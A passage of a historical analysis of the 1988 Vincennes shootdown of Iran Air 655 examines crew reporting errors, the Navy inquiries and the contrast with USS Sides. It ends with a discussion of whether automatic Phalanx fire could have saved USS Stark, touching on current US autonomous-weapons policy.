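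Many of the men in the combat information center on Vincennes remembered a descending aircraft that had answered in Mode II, the military transponder mode. Fogarty's team found a plausible mechanical cause for the Mode II report but had less success explaining the reported descent.

### An IFF answer from the airfield

The crew of Vincennes received IFF answers in two ways. The main computer matched each answer to the aircraft that had sent it. The identification supervisor also had a separate indicator, which showed raw answers from within the range gate, the stretch of range he had set it to cover.

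He set the gate when he selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas, and he kept the symbol selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but he had to move the gate by hand, and it stayed on the airfield. His indicator then displayed replies from any transponder at Bandar Abbas, which was also a military base.

The weather that morning was producing strong ducting, in which layers of air trap radio waves near the surface and carry them much further than usual. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, normally out of range, could therefore have answered in Mode II with code 1100, which American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty also noted that an Iranian C-130 transport, which took off at about the time of the missile launch, was sending Mode I, code 11. An operator could have misread that as Mode II, code 1100.

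Nobody has confirmed which aircraft, if any, sent the reply. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track information to the others over a voice circuit, challenged the aircraft again after the supervisor's report and received only a Mode III reply. This was a good chance to catch the mistake, but he went on calling the aircraft an F-14.

### The descent that never happened

Rogers and his senior officers followed the fight on four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed an aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. Someone had to select the aircraft at a console and read the altitude from a small table of figures called the character read-out. Rogers had the gunboats selected, and he seldom used his own read-out anyway because he thought his operators were better trained to read one. He therefore relied on others to tell him the airliner's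 altitude.

Fogarty compared the altitudes that crew members remembered with the tapes:

| Crew member | When | Remembered | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air controller | 15 miles from the ship | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| Radar operator | 10 miles | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |
| Identification supervisor | During the engagement | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,000 feet, climbing |
| Tactical information coordinator | Missile launch | 10,000 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |

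An altitude of 7,800 feet appears in several accounts and in the ship's own report that day. The airliner did pass through that height, but about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. One man recalled hearing the number after the shot. So some of the crew probably remembered a true reading from the fall as one from before the launch.

That cannot be the full explanation, because people also spoke of a descent before the launch. The tactical information coordinator broke in on the voice circuit whenever there was a gap. He said he did this so that his seniors would not forget the aircraft. By the end he was yelling. Golf Whiskey said he heard continuous reports of falling altitude.

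Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or that he might have swapped the two when reading his screen. The numbers fit this rather well, because over the last few miles the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were close together, with the range falling and the altitude rising. At 12 miles, the airliner was at 12,370 feet. General Crist wrote in his review that the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate produced by reading miles as thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. This doesn't prove a simple misreading, but it makes one more likely than it would otherwise seem.

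Golf Whiskey could have found out whether the aircraft was descending by looking at the read-out on his console. Instead, he told Rogers as a fact that it was. He later told Fogarty's inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

### Scenario fulfilment

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked the Navy for medical advice. A psychiatrist and a physiologist came to Bahrain after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their analysis, Fogarty wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". He wrote that the tactical information coordinator had shown scenario fulfilment, which means fitting new information to an expected story and rejecting what contradicts it. Once the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, he expected it to descend towards the ship.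 The information coordinator also thought the air defence coordinator was inexperienced and weak, so he took the lead himself, and the others accepted his reports.

Scenario fulfilment is hard to test as a diagnosis on one event, since almost any wrong report can be made to fit some story. The best evidence for it is that the tactical information coordinator kept the F-14 label after his own check had returned a civil code. It is also compatible with a misread number, because a man expecting an attack had no reason to recheck a falling figure that would probably have seemed wrong to a man expecting a climb.

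The crew had reason to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and they had flown from there every day since. Intelligence reports had warned of an assault over the American holiday weekend. Iranian fighters had flown during the fighting of 18 April. An Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft to the west had also turned toward the ship in a way that could have helped an attacker find it.

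But airliners also flew from Bandar Abbas, probably more often than fighters did. The timetable for 3 July listed six flight numbers leaving the airport. By comparison, there was one F-14 patrol a day in the previous week and about two patrols a day by pairs of fighters in early June. On these figures alone, an aircraft taking off from there was more likely to be an airliner. The gun battle made a fighter more likely than usual, but the figures still make it harder to excuse how little effect the "possible COMAIR" call had.

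### Crowe's defence of Rogers and Crist's criticism of the watch

Admiral Crowe gave the fullest defence of Rogers in his endorsement of Fogarty's report. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to respond after learning of it. (Fogarty put the time at three minutes and 40 seconds.) Crowe wrote that, given what Rogers believed, "there was no other prudent or responsible course." He held Iran principally responsible, for starting the fight with the gunboats and then letting an airliner fly into it.

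This is a strong argument against punishing Rogers, because a captain has to rely on his crew's reports. But Crowe went further and argued that the errors had made little difference. He wrote that the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy without the F-14 label. An attacker could answer in Mode III or not at all, and a plane at 13,000 feet and nine miles away still had room to dive on the ship. If he was right, better displays and accurate reports would not have prevented the shootdown.

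Fogarty's own findings give some reason to doubt this. He wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" had he relied only on the computer's data, and that altitude was among the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. He listed 16 grounds for the decision to fire. The tapes do not support at least four of them: the Mode II answer, the descent, a turn towards Montgomery and a manoeuvre into an attack position. Another ground was the aircraft's constant bearing. The bearing was constant at first, but it shifted from 025 degrees at 34 miles to 010 degrees at 10 miles, which suggests that the aircraft would have passed to one side. Rogers had also held his fire at 20 miles because there were no radar emissions, so he was still weighing evidence then.

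The unanswered warnings were weaker evidence than Crowe allowed. A briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had said of the military distress frequency that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft", so silence there told the crew almost nothing. On the civil distress frequency an airliner ought to have replied, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it, because he was busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers. Ghasemi adds that the pilot spoke to controllers at Bandar Abbas in English seconds before the launch, on a frequency that Vincennes could not monitor. (Retuning a ship's one civil-band radio could take more than an hour.)

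Ghasemi also reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization found that the warnings went out on the wrong frequency and to a non-existent F-14. This is only partly right, because the recorded calls to an "Iranian F-14" or "Iranian fighter" were on the military frequency, while those on the civil frequency addressed an unknown or unidentified aircraft.

Crist agreed that Rogers had made the right decision on the facts he was given, but he was much harder on the watch. He found that Golf Whiskey had decided early on that the aircraft was an F-14, made no attempt to confirm reports that must have sounded increasingly hysterical, and gave Rogers an erroneous assessment. The last report of a rapid descent, he wrote, "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this report was decisive. Crist rejected Fogarty's recommendation that nobody be disciplined, for reasons that the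 Navy censored. Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard. According to Ghasemi, Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, and the citation did not mention the airliner.

### Human error or bad displays

Fogarty and Crowe both wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, but both recommended changes to its design. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the range gate follow the selected aircraft. He also asked the Navy to find out why the internal voice circuit had degraded under heavy use. Crowe had visited a mock-up of the system with the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci. He thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and suggested marking each aircraft on the large screens as "ascending" or "descending".

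Ghasemi, whose references include Gene Rochlin's book on computerisation, *Trapped in the Net*, argues more broadly that the Navy put a very sophisticated ship into a situation it was never designed for, picking out enemies among civil traffic. Fogarty similarly said that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean. He added that a ship's weapons could often reach further and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

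Human error and bad displays, sometimes presented as competing explanations, describe the same events on Vincennes. The equipment required the supervisor to remember to move the range gate in the middle of a battle, and he forgot. Golf Whiskey did not look at his read-out, and the screens that he and Rogers were both watching did not show altitude. If the gate had followed the aircraft, or if the supervisor had moved it, the Mode II report would probably never have been made. If there had been an arrow on the large screen, or if Golf Whiskey had glanced down at his read-out, someone could have challenged the reported descent.

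Rogers's organisation of the CIC also contributed, because it left the air defence coordinator as little more than a console operator. Golf Whiskey also spoke for the ship on the radio to Bahrain, and Fogarty found that the combined workload made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently. Crist thought the reorganisation was sound but had removed a check on information from the junior operators.

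The displays do not fully explain the shootdown, because some of the crew read them correctly under the same conditions. In radio warnings, men in the CIC gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which closely matched the tapes, and they were reporting a climb less than two minutes before the launch. The displays also do not explain why Vincennes was chasing gunboats, which Commander David Carlson of Sides attributed to the ship's aggressiveness.

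### What the inquiry could not reconcile

Crowe called the altitude error by far the most puzzling mistake. Three other men supported the tactical information coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but it was unclear whether any of them had reached that view independently.

Accounts also differ on when the reports of a descent began. Crowe wrote that the first came when the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The coordinator remembered no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles, and a decline only after that. Judging by its recorded speed, the airliner was between 11 and 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key. The coordinator's reports of a descent would therefore have come just in time to affect the decision if Crowe was right, but too late if the coordinator remembered correctly.

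The origin of the F-14 report is uncertain. Several men thought they had first heard it from the compartment where specialists analysed intercepted signals, but the man on duty there denied reporting it. Fogarty thought the compartment probably did raise the first alert, whereas Crist gave more weight to the identification supervisor's announcement. Other operators remembered seeing the Mode II code on their own screens, although the computer held no such code for the airliner.

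For her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), Dotterway interviewed Rogers and used graphs and regression to compare the crew's recollections with the recorded data. She concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty's inquiry had found, and that the crew's main failure was not telling two aircraft apart. This supported Rogers's argument that a mix-up over track numbers had led the crew to confuse the two.

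The crew could have confused the airliner with another aircraft because its original track number was reused. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the computer on Vincennes matched the two tracks and adopted 4131. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who then called up 4474 would have seen that aircraft's figures instead of the airliner's.

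The tapes show that one operator called up the wrong aircraft for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the ship later reported for the supposed F-14, while the airliner never flew much above 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up involving number 4131, but that does not rule out one involving the old number. However, five seconds at one console does little to explain what so many people believed, and Dotterway relied on recollections that the men may have picked up from one another. The analysts could not recover what Rogers, Golf Whiskey and the TAO did at their consoles, so nobody can check whether any of them called up the wrong aircraft.

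## USS Sides and the view that a calmer command would have held fire

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, also heard that an Iranian F-14 was coming out of Bandar Abbas. He believed the report but judged that the aircraft was no threat. His ship was about 18 nautical miles east of Vincennes, with a less capable radar and the same few minutes to decide. Carlson and other critics of Captain Will Rogers concluded that identifying the aircraft as an F-14 had not made it necessary to shoot, and that a calmer command on Vincennes would have held fire.

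### What the crew of Sides saw

Sides was passing through the Strait of Hormuz that morning to meet a merchant ship it was due to escort. Carlson sent his crew to general quarters after he heard Rogers get permission to fire on the gunboats, so Sides, like Vincennes, was at battle stations when the airliner took off. The two ships shared a data link that gave their crews much the same air picture. USS Elmer Montgomery, the frigate fighting alongside Vincennes, never had the airliner on its radar. Sides was therefore the only other ship nearby whose crew tracked the aircraft and could form their own view of it.

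Fogarty had no data tapes from Sides, so he pieced together the ship's role from testimony and the Vincennes tapes. At about 0648 the frigate's radar detected the airliner 32 miles away, almost due north, at 1,500 feet. The TAO, Lieutenant Richard Thomas, saw that it was crossing rather than approaching, but he had a fire-control radar lock onto it anyway. A message then went out over the link that Sides had weapons on the target.

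A console operator saw the aircraft climb to 5,000 feet at about 0650. About a minute later another man challenged it by radio. He read a transponder altitude of 7,000 feet and a Mode III code of 6707 (the airliner's code was actually 6760), and decided it was a "haj" flight, the American crews' name for the regular Iran Air service across the Gulf. At about 0652 an observer watched it pass its closest point to Sides and keep climbing, to 10,000 or 11,000 feet.

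The crew of Sides then gave the last warning on the civil distress frequency, about 40 seconds before Vincennes launched its missiles. Fogarty recorded that the call identified the aircraft by its direction and distance from Vincennes and by its transponder code, which a pilot would recognise as his own. According to a 1993 case study that the journalist David Evans wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that this was the only warning the pilot could not have mistaken for a call to someone else.

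These men also misremembered some details. Thomas remembered the aircraft at about 10,000 feet when the tapes showed it near 2,500, and a console operator remembered 480 knots when it never flew much faster than 300. But they all remembered it climbing. Some of the altitudes on their screens probably came from Vincennes, whose computer reported 8,500 feet over the link at about 0651 and 10,500 feet at about 0653. So the cruiser's equipment was showing other ships a climbing aircraft shortly before Rogers heard that it was descending.

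### Carlson's reasons

The two lists of Carlson's reasons differ. Fogarty recorded four in 1988: the closest point of approach (how near a contact will pass to the ship if it holds its course), the F-14's poor ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and the lack of precedent. Carlson also noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet. In 1992 he told Evans that the aircraft was climbing, slow and emitting no radar, that it was well within range of his own missiles, and that no F-14 had ever attacked a ship.

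Carlson may simply have shortened his list of reasons in 1992. But he left out the closest point of approach, which was the reason that applied only to Sides, and put first the climb, about which Rogers had been misinformed. The later list therefore makes the two captains' situations look more alike than they were.

The closest point of approach mattered because the airliner was on course to pass much closer to Vincennes than to Sides. When the crew of Sides first detected the airliner, it was 32 miles away, and the course it soon settled on, about 210 degrees, was 35 degrees off the direction to the ship. It would therefore have passed about 32 × sin 35°, or 18 miles, from a stationary ship. Sides was moving, and one of its operators remembered the aircraft at about 15 miles near the end. Both figures are outside the 13-mile range of Iran's Maverick missiles. The same calculation for Vincennes,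 using the airliner's bearing of 018 degrees when it was 16 miles away, gives a closest pass of about three and a half miles.

The tapes confirm that the aircraft was climbing. Its low speed was weaker evidence that it was an airliner, because an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s flew at 350 to 400 on patrol. An F-14 intercepting another aircraft flew at 500 knots or more, so the speed was evidence against a fast attack but did little to distinguish an airliner from a patrolling fighter.

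No American ship detected radar emissions from the aircraft. The ducting that morning would have carried an F-14's radar signals unusually far, so the ships would probably have noticed a fighter searching for them, but a pilot could aim a Maverick by sight with his radar off. Admiral Crowe listed the absence of emissions among the problems that Rogers could not discount, while Carlson counted it as a sign that the aircraft was harmless. Carlson's reading seems better, because a crew whose receivers could not pick up an airliner would expect silence from one, whereas only some kinds of attack would be silent.

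Carlson had good grounds for his view of the F-14. Fogarty found no record of Iranian F-14s bombing ships, although Iran could have modified them to do so. On 26 June the regional headquarters had told Vincennes that the F-14s at Bandar Abbas were an increased threat to allied *aircraft*. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that there was no intelligence that Iran had fitted F-14s with anti-ship missiles, though analysts thought it possible. Crowe, however, cited reports that Iran was trying to do this.

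The argument from precedent depended heavily on the aircraft being an F-14. Iranian F-4s had fired two Mavericks at a tanker in February, some 30 miles from where Vincennes would later launch its missiles. On 18 April another F-4 ignored repeated warnings and kept closing on the cruiser USS Wainwright until the ship fired and damaged it. On 3 July Bandar Abbas had about six F-4s in working order and at least one F-14. The mistaken F-14 label made the aircraft seem less threatening to someone who knew what an F-14 could do. Carlson would have had less reason to relax if he had known only that an Iranian fighter was approaching.

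Carlson told Evans that Iranian military pilots turned back when an American ship put its missile radar on them. He ordered this done to the aircraft he believed was an F-14, and it did not turn. That would have been strange for an F-14 but normal for an airliner, which has no equipment to detect the radar. Carlson therefore had reason to doubt that it was an F-14, but he seems to have asked only whether an F-14 was dangerous.

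### Who knew it was an airliner

Later accounts often merge three separate facts: Carlson judged what he thought was an F-14 to be harmless, some of his men read a civil transponder code and recognised an airliner, and Carlson learned what they had found only after the missiles had hit. Cox, for example, writes that Carlson assessed the aircraft to be a civilian airliner, but Carlson told Evans that he still thought of it as an F-14 when Rogers fired.

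It is less clear when his men recognised the airliner. Evans puts their identification at almost the moment of launch. But the man who read code 6707 remembered an altitude of 7,000 feet at the time, which the airliner passed through about three minutes before the launch. He and another man remembered telling Thomas that it was a haj flight, but Thomas did not remember hearing this. An observer on Sides described growing excitement and yelling in the CIC about a commercial aircraft. Fogarty placed this at about 0653, before the launch.

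All these men gave their accounts after learning that the aircraft was an airliner, and hindsight may have made them remember more certainty than they had felt. The last warning is better evidence because someone on Sides read out a code from the 6700 block before anyone fired, but it does not prove that the speaker understood what the code meant. Mode III by itself proved little, and the headquarters gave ships no list of civil and military codes. Crews relied on what earlier ships' crews had passed on to them.

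The combat information centre on Sides failed in much the same way as the one on Vincennes. Rogers at least acknowledged the "possible COMAIR" call, whereas the men on Sides who recognised a commercial flight did not get word to their captain, Carlson. He judged the danger correctly, but what happened on Sides does not show that a calmer crew would have told its captain in time that the aircraft was a commercial flight.

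### Why Carlson said nothing

There is no sign that Sides told Vincennes of any doubt. In the September 1989 issue of *Proceedings*, the Naval Institute's magazine, Carlson admitted that he had wondered aloud in disbelief when he heard that Rogers meant to fire, but had not thought to push for another look at the transponder code. The Los Angeles Times quoted the passage in *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*.

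Carlson explained to Evans that he had gone through the evidence again and begun to wonder whether he was the one misreading it. Rogers had an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team on board, and Carlson thought, "He must know something I don't know." Cox also says Carlson assumed Vincennes had the better picture. In fact, Rogers did not have the correct data that his ship's advanced equipment held.

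Carlson recalled that the aircraft was at about 7,000 feet when he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot, which would have left about three minutes for a radio call. But Fogarty's chronology, which also depends on memory for this time, puts Carlson's judgement at about 0653, when the aircraft was near 11,000 feet and the launch was less than a minute away.

Carlson's position in the chain of command may also have discouraged him. At about 0650 or 0651, the destroyer squadron commander in Bahrain ordered Vincennes to take tactical control of Sides, so Carlson came under Rogers's orders just as he began to doubt him. Apart from tracking data, the only message about the aircraft that Sides is known to have sent over the link was that it had weapons on the target. Anyone on Vincennes who noticed it might have thought the frigate's crew shared their alarm.

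A call from Carlson might not have stopped the shot, since Rogers had already heard that the aircraft might be commercial and had not changed his mind. But a warning from the captain of another ship 18 miles away would have been harder to dismiss than one voice in a noisy room. Rear Admiral Less, who had agreed to the shot without any data of his own, would probably have heard the call too if Carlson had made it on the circuit Rogers was using.

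Carlson accepted some of the blame. He told Evans that if he had said the contact did not seem like an F-14, and if his own men had come forward about the code, he might have gone back to Rogers and said it was probably an airliner.

### The case against Rogers

Carlson's criticism in *Proceedings* went well beyond the last few minutes before the shootdown. He wrote that he had watched Vincennes for a month and that restraint was "not her long suit". He guessed that the crew was looking for a chance to prove the worth of Aegis in the Gulf. Officers had nicknamed the ship "Robo Cruiser". His criticism concerns what might be called crew posture, meaning how ready a crew is to fight and what it expects to meet.

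The nickname is poor evidence on its own. Evans says the crew of Sides coined it, so it may show little more than what one rival crew thought. Cox attributes it partly to the cruiser's technology and partly to how Rogers handled the ship.

Better evidence comes from 2 June, the second day of Vincennes's first Gulf patrol. The Iranian frigate Alborz had stopped a bulk carrier to search it for war supplies, which international law allowed. Captain Robert Hattan, whom Carlson was about to replace as captain of Sides, thought Vincennes was too close to the Iranian ship. Rogers took control of Sides and ordered Hattan to fall in about 1,500 yards behind Alborz. Hattan objected over the radio that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain released Sides from Rogers's control and ordered Vincennes to back off and watch.

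Hattan confirmed the story to Evans, and the headquarters' decision suggests that Hattan's concern was reasonable. The incident also showed that a frigate captain could successfully challenge Rogers over the radio. A month later, Carlson decided not to challenge him.

Carlson thought the surface battle on 3 July was also avoidable. He wrote that the Iranian boats may have fired only warning shots at the cruiser's helicopter because their crews felt threatened by it. The pilot admitted under oath that he had flown within two or three miles of the boats, closer than the four miles the rules allowed, although he later denied it in a letter to Newsweek. Carlson already knew the helicopter was safe when Rogers asked for permission to fire. If the boats were a real threat, Carlson argued, Rogers did not need permission.

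Evans also gave a chronology that casts doubt on Rogers's account. (Times here are in GMT, three hours behind the ships' clocks that Evans used.) At 0639, Rogers asked to fire at boats that he said were closing on his ships. He crossed into Iranian waters at about 0640 and got permission to fire at 0641. The boats did not turn towards Vincennes until 0642, according to testimony that Crowe gave to a House committee in 1992. Evans concluded that Rogers had chased boats that were heading home. A Navy camera crew on the bridge had also filmed the cruiser passing an Iranian boat whose crew was relaxing on deck.

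The 0642 time for the turn comes from Crowe's spoken testimony four years later, and Evans added "assuming his recollection is correct". Fogarty recorded that Rogers had reported the boats closing at 0639. But if the 0642 time is right, it undermines one of the main grounds for permission to fire.

Cox broadly supports the view of Rogers as an eager captain. He writes that Rogers had repeatedly lobbied Less for a more active role, and that on the morning of 3 July Rogers moved Vincennes 50 miles from its station before the squadron commander overruled him. Fogarty's chronology gives a less damaging account of the move, in which the squadron commander ordered the ship north at 0412 to investigate the gunboats.

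Evans also quoted a letter to Carlson from an officer who had helped run war games at a course Rogers attended. The officer described Rogers as a difficult student who kept breaking the rules of engagement. But he wrote the letter in September 1989, after the shootdown, so his account deserves little weight.

### Replies from Rogers and Crowe

Rogers gave his side in a book, *Storm Center*, and in interviews with Evans and others. He denied that he had been looking for trouble. In the book he said he had tried to calm the Alborz confrontation, which he dated to 14 June, during his second patrol. When Evans challenged the date, Rogers agreed it was wrong and said later editions would correct it. Hattan's account and the order to back off both count against Rogers's claim that he tried to calm the confrontation, though the date correction does not settle the question.

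Rogers gave different reasons for speeding north on 3 July. He told Evans that he wanted his helicopter back under the protection of the ship's missiles. Evans answered that the helicopter could fly away at three times the ship's speed and was already within missile range. Rogers told Navy Times that he lost radio contact with the helicopter beyond 15 miles because of atmospheric conditions. This is a more plausible reason to move closer, but it does not explain why he went on to fight the boats.

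Rogers said he had asked for permission to fire because he was trained to ask his superior when he could. This is a fair answer to Carlson, since a captain may ask out of caution and it would be odd to treat the request as a sign of aggression. Rogers also insisted that he was never in Iranian territorial waters, but navigation data that American naval officers gave to the International Civil Aviation Organization put Vincennes well inside them.

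Rogers said that a second track, far away and descending, had added to his sense of danger. Evans replied that Rogers had announced his intention to shoot before that track appeared. The track therefore could not have prompted the announcement, but it could still have influenced the decision to fire, because Rogers waited until the aircraft was 11 or 12 miles away before shooting.

Crowe defended Rogers again before the House committee in 1992. He acknowledged that the ship had entered Iranian waters but argued that it had a right of innocent passage. Evans objected that a ship chasing gunboats is not passing through. When a congressman asked Crowe whether he found fault with Rogers, he said he had found no "malperformance of a criminal nature", but Evans pointed out that the Navy can hold a captain accountable for much less than a crime.

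### How alike the two decisions were

The comparison with Sides is useful only where the two captains faced similar choices. The table sets out the main differences.

| | Sides | Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | First seen at 32 miles; closest pass about 15 to 18 miles | First seen at 47 miles; 11 to 12 miles away at the decision to fire |
| Workload | At general quarters, watching the airliner and an Iranian patrol aircraft | Gun battle, one gun jammed, helicopter in the air, two other ships to direct |
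| Danger to own ship if the aircraft was hostile | Low unless it turned | High; it was closing and already within Maverick range |
| Information the captain had | F-14 label, climb, no radar emissions | F-14 label, Mode II report, no radar emissions, reported descent |
| Authority | Could defend his own ship; newly under Rogers's control | Could fire on his own authority, and had his superior's consent |
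| Cost of wrongly holding fire | Little immediate risk to Sides | A possible hit on Vincennes |
| Cost of wrongly firing | The loss of an airliner | The loss of an airliner |

The main weakness of the comparison is that the two ships were not in equal danger. Carlson could wait because the aircraft was not coming towards him and he already had a radar lock on it. If it had turned, he would probably have had time to fire. He was deciding whether a crossing aircraft threatened Sides, so his judgement is much weaker evidence of whether he would have let the same aircraft fly within a few miles of his ship during a gun battle.

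The difference between the reports the two captains received is nearly as serious a problem for this view. Carlson said he did not know at the time that men on Vincennes might be telling Rogers the aircraft was diving. Had his own watch told him that, he would not have had the reason he listed first in 1992. Rogers also showed some restraint in the air decision, holding his fire at 20 miles when his air-defence adviser asked to shoot.

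Because of the workload in the CIC on Vincennes, Carlson's clear thinking is a poor guide to how well anyone could have thought there. But if Rogers brought on the gun battle unnecessarily, he was partly responsible for that workload. Evans made this argument about time, writing that Rogers had raced towards the boats for half an hour and could have gone more slowly and sorted out the situation. A slower approach might have left Rogers free to watch the airliner, though its flight would still have lasted only seven minutes.

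Differences in equipment and authority do little to justify Rogers's decision to fire. Sides had the less capable radar, and its captain, Carlson, received the same false identification of the aircraft. Rogers had permission to fire but no order to, so he could have waited. Both captains also knew that the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield during a battle and was not answering radio calls. Crowe cited these facts in Rogers's defence, but they did not persuade Carlson that an attack was coming. Crowe's remaining arguments are mostly that the aircraft was heading for Vincennes and that the ship was already in a fight.

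The comparison supports the claim that a captain could be told an aircraft was an F-14, get no reply by radio, and still not conclude that it was attacking. It is much less certain that a calmer captain would have held fire, as Rogers's critics often claim, after hearing that the aircraft was diving at his ship. The evidence of aggressiveness is more relevant to why Vincennes was fighting in Iranian waters at all.

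Carlson told the investigators that the two ships together had enough information to prevent the shootdown, if their crews had processed it properly. He complained to Evans that the report never addressed this. He suspected that the Navy could not blame him without also blaming Rogers, and then Less for letting Rogers open fire on the boats.

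## Would automatic fire have saved USS Stark?

Stark's crew could not defend the ship until someone in the combat information center understood that it was under attack, and by then the first missile was in the air. A Phalanx set to automatic could have fired whether or not Lieutenant Moncrief, the tactical action officer, had recognized the attack. Whether that would have saved the ship depends on the time available and on whether the gun could have hit a missile given the ship's heading.

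### The case for weapons that need no command

The argument for automatic fire starts from the number of people a warning must pass through before the ship shoots. On Stark, the lookout's warning of an inbound missile reached the CIC but not Moncrief. Better training might have fixed that, but even in a good crew each person who passes on a warning adds seconds, and an Exocet covers a mile about every six seconds.

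The case for automatic fire is stronger against missiles than against aircraft. A pilot's intentions are hard to judge from his course and his silence, as the crew of Vincennes found. There is much less doubt about an object a mile or two away that is flying just above the water, straight at the ship, at nearly the speed of sound. Supporters of automatic defence can argue that an officer should use his judgement earlier, when choosing the gun's setting, without claiming that a computer has better judgement than he does.

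The U.S. Naval Institute took roughly this view in 1988, arguing that Moncrief should have put Phalanx on automatic when the Iraqi aircraft turned towards the ship, as well as locking on a radar and changing course. In the week of the attack, unnamed officials had told the Los Angeles Times that Phalanx was the only system aboard with a realistic chance of defending the ship.

In 2026 the argument extends well beyond ships' guns. In April the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and includes a prediction that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a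 human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may be true of what the department calls AI, but Phalanx could already select and strike targets by itself in 1987.

In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make the related argument that people "cannot process the data volume or decision tempo" of a war between unmanned systems. Their main evidence comes from Ukraine, where by their count drones fly about 80 per cent of strike missions and it may take three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. They also think delay is harmful, because Russia is learning from the autonomous systems it already uses.

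The argument for automatic fire is mostly that there are too many drones for too few people to handle. Stark's watch had one aircraft to follow and tracked it continuously until the missiles hit. If the ship needed automation, it must have been because the crew had too little time to respond.

### What American policy allows

The Pentagon's rules on such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) still seems to be the current version. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest revision. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, or by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no replacement seems to have been published by early October.

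Just Security also complains that people use the directive's categories interchangeably. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". Such a system is "operator-supervised" if a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Phalanx is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode and appears to be semi-autonomous in manual mode.

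A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the military fields it. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets (broadly, equipment). An Exocet clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a piloted aircraft does.

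American policy therefore grants an exemption for almost exactly the situation Stark was in, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. The exemption covers only the senior review. The weapon still has to pass realistic tests, and its controls have to show trained operators what it is doing. Captain Brindel thought his Phalanx was in manual when it was in standby, so clearer feedback on its status might have helped him more than any exemption. The directive also does not specify when a captain should switch a gun to automatic.

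### How much time the crew had

An Exocet's speed is usually given as Mach 0.9, or about 306 metres a second at sea level. At that speed, a missile fired from 22.5 nautical miles away would take about 136 seconds to arrive (22.5 × 1,852 / 306), and one fired from 15.5 nautical miles away would take about 94 seconds.

These times fit the evidence. In the report released by the U.S. Navy Office of the Judge Advocate General, Rear Admiral Sharp put the first launch at about 2107 and the first hit at about 2109. The second missile hit 20 to 30 seconds later, so the pilot must have fired it a little over a minute after the first. He would have flown the seven miles between the two launches at 350 to 400 knots, which is plausible. Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history blog, also puts the launches a minute apart.

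The ship's radars could not have detected the missile for all of that time, because the curve of the Earth hides distant objects flying just above the sea. A standard approximation for the radar horizon in kilometres is 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. With an antenna 15 to 25 metres up and a missile at 5 metres (illustrative heights), the horizon is about 14 to 16 nautical miles away. The first Exocet would have crossed it 80 to 100 seconds before impact. Some weather conditions can bend radar waves and extend this distance, but a target this small is also hard to detect at the horizon.

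Counting back from the first hit gives this budget:

| Seconds before the first hit | Event |
|---|---|
| 136 | Pilot fires the first Exocet from 22.5 miles |
| 82 to 97 | First missile comes over the radar horizon |
| 64 to 74 | Pilot fires the second Exocet from 15.5 miles |
| About 50 | Last chance to send someone out to arm the chaff |
| 12 | First missile is 4,000 yards away, the longer estimate of Phalanx's range |
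| 6 | First missile is one mile away, the shorter estimate |

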